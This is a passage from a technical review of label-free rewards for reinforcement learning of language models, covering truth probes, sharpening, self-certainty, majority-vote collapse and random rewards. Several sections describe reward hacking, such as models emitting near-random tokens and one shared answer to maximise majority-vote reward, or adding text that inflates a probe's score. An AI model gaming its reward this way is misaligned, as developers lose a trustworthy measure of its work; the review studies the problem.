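The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the mass-mean directions changed the model's verdict far more than the logistic directions. Classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a model relies on a direction.

In the last row, a mass-mean direction trained only on likely and unlikely text moved the 13B model's verdict on false statements 70% of the way to "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because the experiment used only Spanish statements, for which truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. The interventions show that the model uses these directions when it judges a statement, but they can't show that it uses truth instead of likelihood. Repeating them on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89,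 would be a much better test.

### Sentence length and word frequency

The criticism that truth probes correlate with sentence length and word frequency rests on a misreading. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) attributes this finding to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), but the earlier paper makes the claim about the probability that the language model assigns to the whole sentence.

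Like the summed log probabilities discussed earlier, this probability falls with every added word, and it falls most for rare words. Azaria and Mitchell report no correlation coefficient for either sentence probability or the probe, so the strength of the supposed finding is unknown. Their evidence is a table of 17 example statements, which includes these:

| Statement | True? | Sentence probability | Probe score |
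|---|---|---|---|
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | yes | 6.64 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.90 |
| Humans don't need water | no | 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | yes | 2.89 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | yes | 1.52 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.71 |
| The Earth is flat | no | 5.27 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| The Earth is flat like a pancake | no | 3.88 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |

The false statement about water is about 400,000 times more probable than the true one. Across all 17 statements, sentence probability has an AUROC of 0.24, while the probe's is 0.97. These figures are calculated from the published table, whose examples are illustrative, not a random sample.

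Azaria and Mitchell take the first pair as evidence that sentence length affects the probability but not the probe's score. The pair is weak evidence, because a probe that gave longer sentences higher scores would also rank it correctly. The pancake example is more useful, since the longer false statement gets a slightly lower score. Neither example rules out a moderate effect of length.

Their broader results suggest that the probe detects more than wording. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, and it averaged 71% accuracy with the language model OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B. A classifier using text representations from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%. That gap is much larger than the one between probes and text baselines for reasoning traces, but BERT may lack the facts needed to judge the statements.

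The probe did less well on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written. At the most accurate layer, it reached 64% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76, and it classified about 70% of the statements as true although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that it classifies any sentence that seems plausible as true. Rewards apply to text that the model writes, so this result is more relevant to training than the higher accuracy on prepared statements.

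### The same direction under negation

A truth direction also depends on the layer it comes from. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, these probes separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

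To explain this reversal, Poulis and colleagues measured two directions that *Truth is Universal* (2024) had introduced. The general truth direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction also separates them, but negation reverses the order:

| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
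| Paris is in France | yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | no | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | no | − | + |

At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. This wording is easy to misread, because the polarity-dependent direction does more than mark the word "not". A direction that marked only that word would give a true and a false statement the same score if both were negated or both were not, so it wouldn't separate true from false.

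The last column is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with its own country. An early-layer probe may therefore be detecting that the words belong together, or that the sentence is likely. Likelihood also correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. Poulis and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what Marks and Tegmark found in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements is opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and aligned towards the end.

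### Other tasks and other prompts

The best layer for reading truth also varied with the task in experiments by Poulis and colleagues. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities.

Probes also transferred unevenly between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, which is hard to explain by shared wording. But a probe trained on pairs of cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on those longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present in a direction that training on pairs didn't find. Poulis and colleagues attribute such failures to task difficulty, but they acknowledge that they can't rule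 out an effect of length, since the harder statements are also longer.

Probes on arithmetic became much weaker when the calculations had two or three operations, but probes may still work on written solutions to mathematics problems. The model had to judge "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without writing any working, so it may never have computed the right answer. A written solution includes the intermediate results.

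Truth directions also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. But the instruction sometimes helped directions learned on one task work on another. Transfer from two-operation sums to simple facts was weak without the instruction and reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it.

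Earlier searches for a universal direction also had mixed results. As Poulis and colleagues recount, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions transferred well to simple logical transformations of statements but less well to question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU and TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, a single flat boundary between true and false across many tasks. Probes trained on one task did not transfer, but training on more than 40 varied datasets improved the results. The variety probably helps because a misleading feature such as word association may match truth in one dataset but is unlikely to match it in all of them.

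### Using a truth direction as a reward

A direction found by CCS would be a risky reward because its sign is unknown. If the sign is wrong, every advantage in GRPO reverses, and training favours the false answers. A few labelled examples would determine the sign, but the method would then need labels. Even with the right sign, the search finds whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states, a weakness it shares with Latent-GRPO's search for the main cluster. Among rollouts, that feature could be format or whether they finished.

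Directions trained on labels are more promising. The tests on statements avoid one weakness of the probe studies on mathematics, because a probe can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" by recognising an easy question. But the labels need to cover negated sentences, the relevant task and the prompt used in training, and researchers need further labelled examples to choose the layer. If the reward came from an early layer, a false sentence containing "not" could earn more than a true one, and because the policy chooses its own wording, training would make such sentences more common.

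The text before an answer can also change the answer's score. Schouten and colleagues placed related sentences before the statements they probed, then replaced them with unrelated sentences or random characters. The replacements often changed the probe's output, even though they should not have affected whether the statement was true. In a rollout, the policy writes the text before the final answer, so it could learn to add sentences that raise the score without making the answer correct. Reading the text with a frozen copy of the model would not prevent this, because the added sentences would affect the copy's hidden states too.

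## Why does accuracy rise under intrinsic rewards, and when does it fall?

None of the signals examined so far measures only correctness, yet training on several of them raised accuracy. One reason, which researchers call sharpening, is that a model often prefers the right answer before training, so a reward that strengthens its preferences makes it right more often. Another reason is that training can teach a model to finish its answers in a form the grader can read. Neither effect requires the reward to contain information about which answers are correct.

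### Strengthening what the model already prefers

The objective that Du and colleagues used for choosing answers, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, is also common in training, and its solution shows how sharpening works. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref(y) is the starting probability of answer y, π(y) is its new probability and r(y) is its reward. At the maximum, a small increase in π(y) must be worth the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would help. The value of a small increase is

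r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reward is 1 for the more common one and 0 for the other, and β is 0.5. The more common answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, and then divided by Z. If the correct answer starts at 60%, it rises to 0.6 × 7.39 / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4), which is about 92%. If it starts at 40%, the wrong answer gets the reward and the correct one falls to about 8%.

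Whether overall accuracy rises or falls depends on the mix of questions. With seven questions of the first kind and three of the second, average accuracy rises from 54% to 67%. With three of the first kind and seven of the second, it falls from 46% to 33%.

The penalty limits how far the model moves from the original only if it keeps comparing the model with the original. He et al. analyse repeated majority voting in which each round starts from the current model instead. In the example, the more common answer then rises from 60% to 92%, then 98.8%, then 99.8%. They prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, assuming that this answer stays the most common and that every update raises its probability. They also extend the analysis to confidence rewards.

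Penalizing the model for moving away from a fixed reference provides little protection at the settings people use. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001. At that weight, an answer that started with 51% of the probability would end up with nearly all of it.

On the training questions, sharpening should therefore make a single answer about as accurate as a majority vote by the original model. For Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, for example, the majority vote was nearly 12 points more accurate than an answer picked at random.

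He et al. looked for sharpening directly by training a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's preferred answer was wrong.

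### Gains from readable answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated right answers from readable ones. They trained models on MATH with three confidence rewards and counted how many of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 were right and in the required format:

| Training step | Right, readable format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
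| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that accepts only the required format would count 28 more correct answers after 20 steps, although the total number correct had fallen by two. By step 40, the graded score had returned to its starting value, and the model was solving 30 fewer problems. The paper gives the last total as 235, but that appears to be the number of wrong answers, since the first two columns add up to 261.

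The authors attribute the early gain to shorter responses, which more often reach a boxed answer before the length limit. It fits this explanation that models that already followed instructions gained little. When they blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, blends with at most 15% of the tuned version improved a lot when trained with self-certainty as the reward, while a blend with 20% barely improved.

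### Self-certainty

Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced, replaces GRPO's correctness reward with self-certainty. For an answer of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the reward is

R = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t)

KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/V) Σ_v log(V · p_t(v))

Here U gives every token the same probability, and p_t(v) is the model's probability for token v at step t. With a three-token vocabulary, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 score 0.93, and probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 score 1.27.

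The top token is equally likely in the last two cases, so the difference comes entirely from the unlikely tokens. The formula gives equal weight to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary. Self-certainty therefore depends mostly on how improbable the model makes the tokens it would almost never write, rather than on a judgement about the answer.

Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor matched GRPO with correct labels on mathematics benchmarks and generalised better to other tasks such as writing code. In *No Free Lunch*, self-certainty also raised accuracy at first, but the gains did not last. How Intuitor compares with training on correct labels therefore depends on when training stops.

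### Consistency and volatility

A right answer might also reveal itself through the reasoning that leads to it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, propose that in a correct solution, the intermediate steps increasingly favour the solution's own final answer (high consistency) and rarely favour other candidate answers (low volatility). They measure both using the model's likelihoods. Their method, CoVo, combines the measurements from all n rollouts that reach the same answer. In the form He and colleagues give, the reward is

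R = (1/n) ‖ Σ_i Con_i · (cos Vol_i, sin Vol_i) ‖ + curiosity bonus

Each rollout contributes a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. The formula adds the vectors and divides the length of their sum by n. The curiosity bonus encourages varied attempts.

If two rollouts both have a consistency of 0.8 and a volatility of 0.1, the first term is 0.8. If both have a volatility of 0.9, the term is still 0.8, because the two arrows still point the same way. If one has a volatility of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the term falls to 0.74. In this form, the first term penalises differences in volatility among the rollouts but not volatility itself.

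Unlike a majority vote, CoVo divides by n, so an answer earns no extra reward for being more common. If three rollouts answer 15 with a consistency of 0.5 and one answers 12 with a consistency of 0.9, the single rollout gets the higher reward, before any curiosity bonus. This could favor a correct minority answer, but a rollout that reaches a wrong answer in its first few lines and spends the rest justifying it would also be consistent.

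Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that CoVo matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with correct labels on a range of reasoning benchmarks. This shows that the reward can produce gains, but they could come from sharpening.

### When accuracy turns down

Several groups kept training after the early gains and saw accuracy fall. Most of the runs below used DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems:

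| Model | Reward | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on MATH | self-certainty or entropy | accuracy fell after about step 20 | *No Free Lunch* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | majority vote | accuracy peaked at steps 400–600 | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B base, most stable settings | majority vote | collapse around step 1,000 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | majority vote | rewards almost all wrong by step 200 | He and colleagues |
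| Llama-3.1-8B base | majority vote | collapse by step 40 | He and colleagues |

The step numbers are not directly comparable, because each step used 128 prompts in *No Free Lunch* and 16 in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues. The first three downturns came after roughly 2,600, 6,400–9,600 and 70,000 prompts, so no fixed number of steps is safe.

Before accuracy fell, training on the majority vote roughly doubled the accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' model on three held-out competition tests. When they trained on MATH or old AIME problems, peak accuracy matched that of training with correct answers. On DAPO-17k, it reached about 75% of the final performance with correct answers.

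After accuracy peaked on DAPO-17k, it collapsed while the majority-vote reward jumped. The model was writing what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Such answers all match, so they receive the highest possible reward.

Accuracy can fall because one network answers all the questions, so an update on one can change the answers to others. The network can then abandon its initial majority answers and earn the same reward by giving one answer to every question. This breaks an assumption in the proof by He and colleagues, which shows that sharpening brings accuracy to the original model's majority-vote accuracy if each question's majority answer stays the same.

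A reward's formula affects answer length but doesn't fully determine it. He and colleagues found that rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, while rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive padding. Both results fit the arithmetic, since extra tokens lower a product of probabilities, and predictable tokens can lower average entropy. But some runs in *No Free Lunch* suddenly produced much shorter answers even though all three rewards were averages.

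*No Free Lunch* suggests that accuracy falls because the model stops reconsidering its work. As training reduced entropy, the frequency of words such as "but" and "wait" fell from 0.054 to 0.034 for Qwen3-1.7B over 80 steps. He et al. object that low entropy can't be the whole explanation, because base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible if base models have more formatting errors to fix at first and weaker mathematical preferences to rely on later.

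### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues avoided the drop in accuracy by stopping training when accuracy on 1% of DAPO-17k peaked. This works, but it requires some correct answers, so the intrinsic reward does not completely replace checking against them.

They also tried two methods that need no labels. In the first, they used the original model's votes to choose an answer to each question, then kept those answers fixed during training. This performed about as well as constantly updating the votes and was much more stable. Because the fixed answers differ between questions, a model that gives the same answer to everything no longer gets a high reward. In the second, they trained only on the one-third of questions with the strongest initial agreement, which delayed the collapse considerably.

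Training on very few questions also helps prevent collapse. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but consistently saw reward hacking with 512 or more. With 32 questions, the model moved about half as far from its starting point as with 512. They suggest that the model can fit a small set with local changes, while a large set pushes it towards a general rule such as always giving the same answer.

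This makes it comparatively safe to train on the test questions themselves, since a competition usually has only 30 or 40. When Shafayat and colleagues did this on AIME 2024, the model came to give the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem. Accuracy stayed high because the answers mostly differed from problem to problem. The gain over a majority vote among the model's answers before this training was small, as we would expect from sharpening.

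The model's initial ability also affects how long it can train without labels. He et al. trained seven models until fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agreed with the correct ones. The models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. They present this measure as a test that takes little compute and needs no labels, but calculating the percentage requires the correct answers.

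### A reward for short answers

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested whether confidence is needed at all. Alongside confidence rewards, they used a reward that depended only on length:

R = −T / T_max

where T_max is the maximum number of tokens, here about 4,000. A 1,000-token answer gets −0.25 and a 3,000-token answer gets −0.75, whatever they contain. The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks:

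| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 42.7 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 24.9 |
| correct answers | 51.0 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 26.4 |
| low total entropy | 52.2 | 60.7 | 44.4 | collapse |
| low average entropy | 51.2 | 55.7 | 44.0 | collapse |
| short length | 52.7 | 63.1 | 44.7 | collapse |

On both Qwen models, penalising length worked slightly better than rewarding correct answers. On the larger model, it also worked much better than rewarding low average entropy. The authors conclude that penalising length works better than penalising uncertainty.

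A likelier explanation is that the models were reaching the output limit before they finished answering. The Qwen models were in thinking mode, and before training the 8B model scored below the 1.7B model, which is easier to explain by cut-off answers than by mathematical ability. Zhang, Cheng and Chu suspect that the length reward helps the model finish within the limit. If so, the 22-point gain on Qwen3-8B could come largely from learning to finish before the cutoff.

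Every label-free reward eventually led to collapse. The scores in the table come from the checkpoints with the highest validation accuracy. Choosing those checkpoints requires correct answers to check against, so the scores show the best case. On the distilled Llama model, the gains were at most 0.8 points and collapse followed quickly. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, got worse from the start with every label-free reward.

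In another experiment, the reward summed a measure of confidence over the tokens, so each extra token added to the total. All four models collapsed immediately. A long, predictable text can get a high reward this way without solving the problem.

### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested rewards that contain no useful information about correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

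One explanation for why random rewards have an effect is the clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out over time, because rewards decided by a coin toss give every answer an average advantage of zero. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12 before it is clipped. A token at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping limits its fall but never its rise. Random updates could therefore favour tokens that are already likely. In Qwen's case, this might strengthen a useful tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

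Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect ones produced small, unstable gains or none. This is good evidence that memorisation contributed to the original result, although the new calculations also differ from competition problems in other ways.

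*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training data probably did not overlap with Qwen's. Qwen could still have memorised the test set, however. The paper also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an argument that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family also improve. It considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

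The newest experiments suggest that the input also affects accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Its accuracy after 500 steps depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the string. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper suggests that the instruction elicits useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

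He et al. obtained a similar result with rewards that were almost all wrong. They selected 32 training problems on which the model's majority answer was usually incorrect and trained the model on the majority vote. After 100 steps, the majority answer was never right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition test still improved. The model can't have improved by learning which answers were correct.

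These results show that any gain under an intrinsic reward needs to be compared with the gain from random rewards, using the same model, prompts and settings. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only 7.7 points of the gain depend on correctness. An intrinsic reward that gained 25 points on that model would look almost as good as correct rewards, but it would beat random rewards by only 3.6 points. The same concern applies to VIGOR's large gains on a Qwen2.5 model and to Latent-GRPO's results on Qwen3, though the effect of random rewards could be larger or smaller in those experiments.

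### Rewarding changes in the hidden states

A signal can also predict correctness reasonably well and still fail as a reward. Hajrullahu (2025), in *Learning from Within*, a master's thesis at LMU Munich, measured how much an answer's hidden states change from layer to layer. H_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, averaged over the answer's tokens, and L is the last layer. The score adds two averages over the layers:

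E = mean(‖H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ‖) / Z + mean(‖H_{ℓ+1} − 2H_ℓ + H_{ℓ−1}‖) / Z

Z = ‖H_L − H_0‖

The first term measures how far the hidden state moves between layers, and the second how much its path bends. If the hidden state goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), the average step is 1, Z is 2 and the path is straight, so E is 0.5. If it goes through (1, 1) instead, the steps are longer and the path bends, so E rises to 1.71. The score is therefore higher when the hidden state takes a detour between the same endpoints.

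Hajrullahu first trained models with a reward that was 90% accuracy and 10% format, and recorded E without rewarding it. Rollouts with higher E were substantially more likely to be correct, especially for larger models. But Hajrullahu computed the AUROC on raw scores pooled across prompts, so part of this relationship may arise because easy questions get both higher E and more correct answers.

Hajrullahu then used E as the only reward, with the same min-max scaling within each group as Latent-GRPO. The 1.5B and 3B models quickly lost accuracy, and Hajrullahu stopped those runs early. The 7B model completed its run without a stable gain in accuracy. Training easily raised the reward for all three models while correctness declined.

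Some of the decline may be a grading problem. The training software accepted only boxed answers with the required reasoning tags, and the new reward did not encourage that format. *No Free Lunch* reports the reverse, with training making answers readable to the grader without making more of them correct. Keeping the 10% format reward in the second experiment would have shown how much of the lost accuracy came from answers the grader couldn't read.

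## What tests would show that an intrinsic reward measures correctness?

A score can rank finished answers well and still fail once training starts to raise it, so no single experiment can show that a reward measures correctness. But researchers can rule out most misleading signals cheaply, using answers they have already collected, before they pay for any training. A sensible order would be:

1. Regrade a random sample of the labels to find their error rate.
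2. Sample many answers per prompt and compute the within-problem AUROC, since difficulty alone can produce a high pooled one. If each of n prompts supplies one right and one wrong answer, the standard error near chance is 0.5/√n, so it takes about 400 prompts to tell 0.55 from 0.5.
3. Compare the score with a question-only baseline and with a text baseline trained on the same labels, ideally a fine-tuned language model.
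4. Repeat the ranking on prompts where the most common answer is wrong but some rollouts are right.
5. Alter the earlier reasoning and see whether the scores still follow correctness.
6. Intervene on the hidden states, if the claim is that the model uses the signal.
7. Train with the reward, and also with a majority-vote reward and a random reward under the same conditions, since even random rewards can raise accuracy.
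8. Measure accuracy against the ground truth throughout training, and keep testing the score on new rollouts.

Prompts where most rollouts share a wrong answer need a separate result, because an average over all prompts can hide a score's failure on them. For example, a score might count how many rollouts gave the same answer. If five rollouts share a wrong answer and three are right, every wrong rollout scores higher than every right one, so the AUROC is 0. The AUROC is 1 on prompts where the right answer wins the vote. If that happens on 80% of prompts, the average is 0.80, and the score looks like a good measure of correctness even though it only counts votes.

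Besides difficulty, Bulut cites two objections to correctness probes. Their scores can track how well a step fits the earlier text, and changing hidden states along a probe's direction may not improve the reasoning. Tests that alter the reasoning examine the first objection, and interventions on hidden states examine the second.

### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in the labels can make a score look worse or better than it is. Suppose first that a judge's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that are actually wrong, and b the share labelled incorrect that are actually right. Then

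measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82, and a perfect probe scores only 0.90. Random errors lower the measured AUROC of every probe that beats chance, but they don't change which probe scores higher.

Labeling errors do more damage when a probe can learn them. If a judge mislabels five of 50 right answers and five of 50 wrong ones, a probe that copies the judge exactly has an AUROC of 1.00 on the judge's labels and 0.90 on the true labels. A probe that is always right has an AUROC of only 0.90 on the judge's labels, so a researcher with no other labels would choose the probe that copies the judge's errors.

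The formula also gives a rough check on RLFR, whose labels came from Gemini. If the label errors are random, the measured AUROC can't exceed 1 − (a + b)/2, and RLFR's classification probe reached 0.94. So either a and b add up to at most 0.12, or the probe has learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

### Altered reasoning

An altered-reasoning test changes the text before the step being scored and keeps the step itself the same. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) reports one on tasks where a model calls tools over several turns, such as looking something up and then using the result. GPT-4o-mini rewrote one earlier turn to contain a plausible mistake, such as a wrong tool call or a misread result, while the final turn stayed word for word the same. Linear probes on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the unaltered text, then scored the final turn in both versions.

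The hidden-state probes became much less accurate after the altered text. Probes on attention features, such as the share of each attention head's weight that goes to earlier turns, lost less accuracy. On ToolBench, one of the two benchmarks, the hidden-state probes classified 85–90% of final turns correctly when the mistake was one turn back, but only 60–68% when it was seven or more turns back. Kim and colleagues suggest that the hidden states come to reflect the mistaken account as the text grows. But distant mistakes occur only in long tasks, which may be harder to judge anyway.

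A second experiment tested whether probes score a correct next turn above a wrong one that fits the earlier text better. For example, if a tool reports a price of 12 euros and an earlier turn misreads it as 21, the correct next turn goes back to 12, contradicting the earlier turn, while the wrong one continues with 21. On such pairs, all three hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, while the attention probe scored well above it. Using one of these hidden-state probes as a reward could therefore penalise a policy for correcting its own mistakes.

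The paper gives two descriptions of the text that comes before each turn, and the difference affects how strongly this result supports the coherence explanation. In the main text, both the right and wrong turns follow altered text. In the appendix, the wrong turn follows clean text and the right turn follows altered text. In the appendix's version, a probe that gave lower scores after any mistake would also fail, even if it didn't track coherence.

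The alterations need checking too. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), two people and a language model judged 1,000 corrupted solutions. All three agreed on 925 and judged 24.5% of those incoherent. Kim and colleagues altered tool calls but kept the tool's original replies, so some of their altered texts may contain an obvious mismatch that has little to do with reasoning.

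*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that in five models, a probe detected mistakes inserted into the context with an AUROC above 0.98 but didn't predict whether a mistake would reach the final answer. A test that alters a model's reasoning should therefore record both whether the text contains an error and whether the final answer is wrong. A reward based only on detecting errors would penalise a rollout in which the model makes a mistake and then fixes it.

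Kim and colleagues built their own reward, PAIR, by giving a second logistic classifier both the hidden-state probe's score and the attention features. They trained this classifier on clean and altered text, then used its output to reward each turn in GRPO:

| Reward | Success on GTA | Success on ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| final outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| hidden-state probe, last token | 13.7% | 38.4% |
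| GPT-4o-mini scores each turn | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

The last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on GTA and 0.77 on ToolBench, yet rewarding its scores worked no better than rewarding the outcome alone. PAIR's lead over GPT-4o-mini is less clear, because its reward also includes a bonus for turns that score above the rollout's average so far. Without that bonus, PAIR reached 23.0% and 41.5%, slightly below GPT-4o-mini. The GTA results rest on only 53 scored tasks and varied by four to six points between random seeds.

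### Changing the hidden states

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a probe that predicts errors can also help to prevent them. On 200 held-out problems from MATH-500, their probe predicted Qwen2.5-3B's errors with an AUROC of about 0.95, and Qwen2.5-7B's with 0.74. They then steered the models by changing the hidden state h during generation:

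h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. If h has a component of 3 along ŵ, α = 1 reduces it to 0 and α = 8 turns it into −21.

The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8. Even with 200 problems, the standard error of such a difference could be about five points, so none of these changes is strong evidence of an effect. The experiment also needed a control to test whether disturbing the hidden states in any direction would change accuracy as much. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes such a control, comparing a probe's direction with a random direction at the same strengths.

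Yuan and colleagues regard activation patching as their strongest test. They took hidden states from a correct attempt and put them into a new attempt at the same problem. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35% on the 3B model, and to zero when they averaged the two sets of states with equal weights. They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hidden states from one solution may not fit the text of another, so patching can break the computation whatever role the error signal plays. When the researchers subtracted only the error direction, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The published percentages fit a set of 15 problems, so the model may have solved seven instead of five. That difference is too small to establish a benefit, but it doesn't support the claim that every intervention failed. Subhnil and colleagues say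 more cautiously that steering did not raise accuracy consistently.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic game of combining six numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model can reach 425 by computing 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450 and gets stuck, it can write a special token and return to an earlier state.

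A program can work out whether the target is still reachable from any state, so the labels for intermediate steps are exact. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of a solution. Nwadike and colleagues tried steering with probe weights, differences between average states, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, but none of these consistently improved the reasoning.

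Even the vectors optimised to produce correct answers didn't work reliably, so the failure of a probe's vector is only weak evidence about what the probe measures. The right next move differs from one puzzle to another, so adding the same vector each time may be too crude a way to select it.

A failed intervention therefore doesn't rule out using a signal as a reward, because a reward only has to rank attempts. For example, the standard reward for mathematics is a rule that compares the answer with a reference, and this rule has no effect on the model's reasoning while it writes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test reinforcement learning with the probe's score as the reward.

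Raising a model's accuracy by steering it along a direction in its hidden states doesn't show that the direction measures correctness. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along a direction for question difficulty. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on MATH500 and shortened the answers. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model solved the problem. The direction was fitted to difficulty ratings of the questions, not to whether the model's attempts were right or wrong.

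The most important result for rewards in the study by Yuan and colleagues comes from using the probe to choose among 12 attempts. On the 3B model, the probe reached 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. On the 7B model, it reached 70%, below both a random choice (72%) and a majority vote (75%). On problems that the 3B model sometimes solved, the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to a within-problem AUROC of roughly 0.65. This weak ranking is a better reason to doubt the probe as a reward than the failed attempt to steer the model by changing its hidden states.

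### Probes that go out of date

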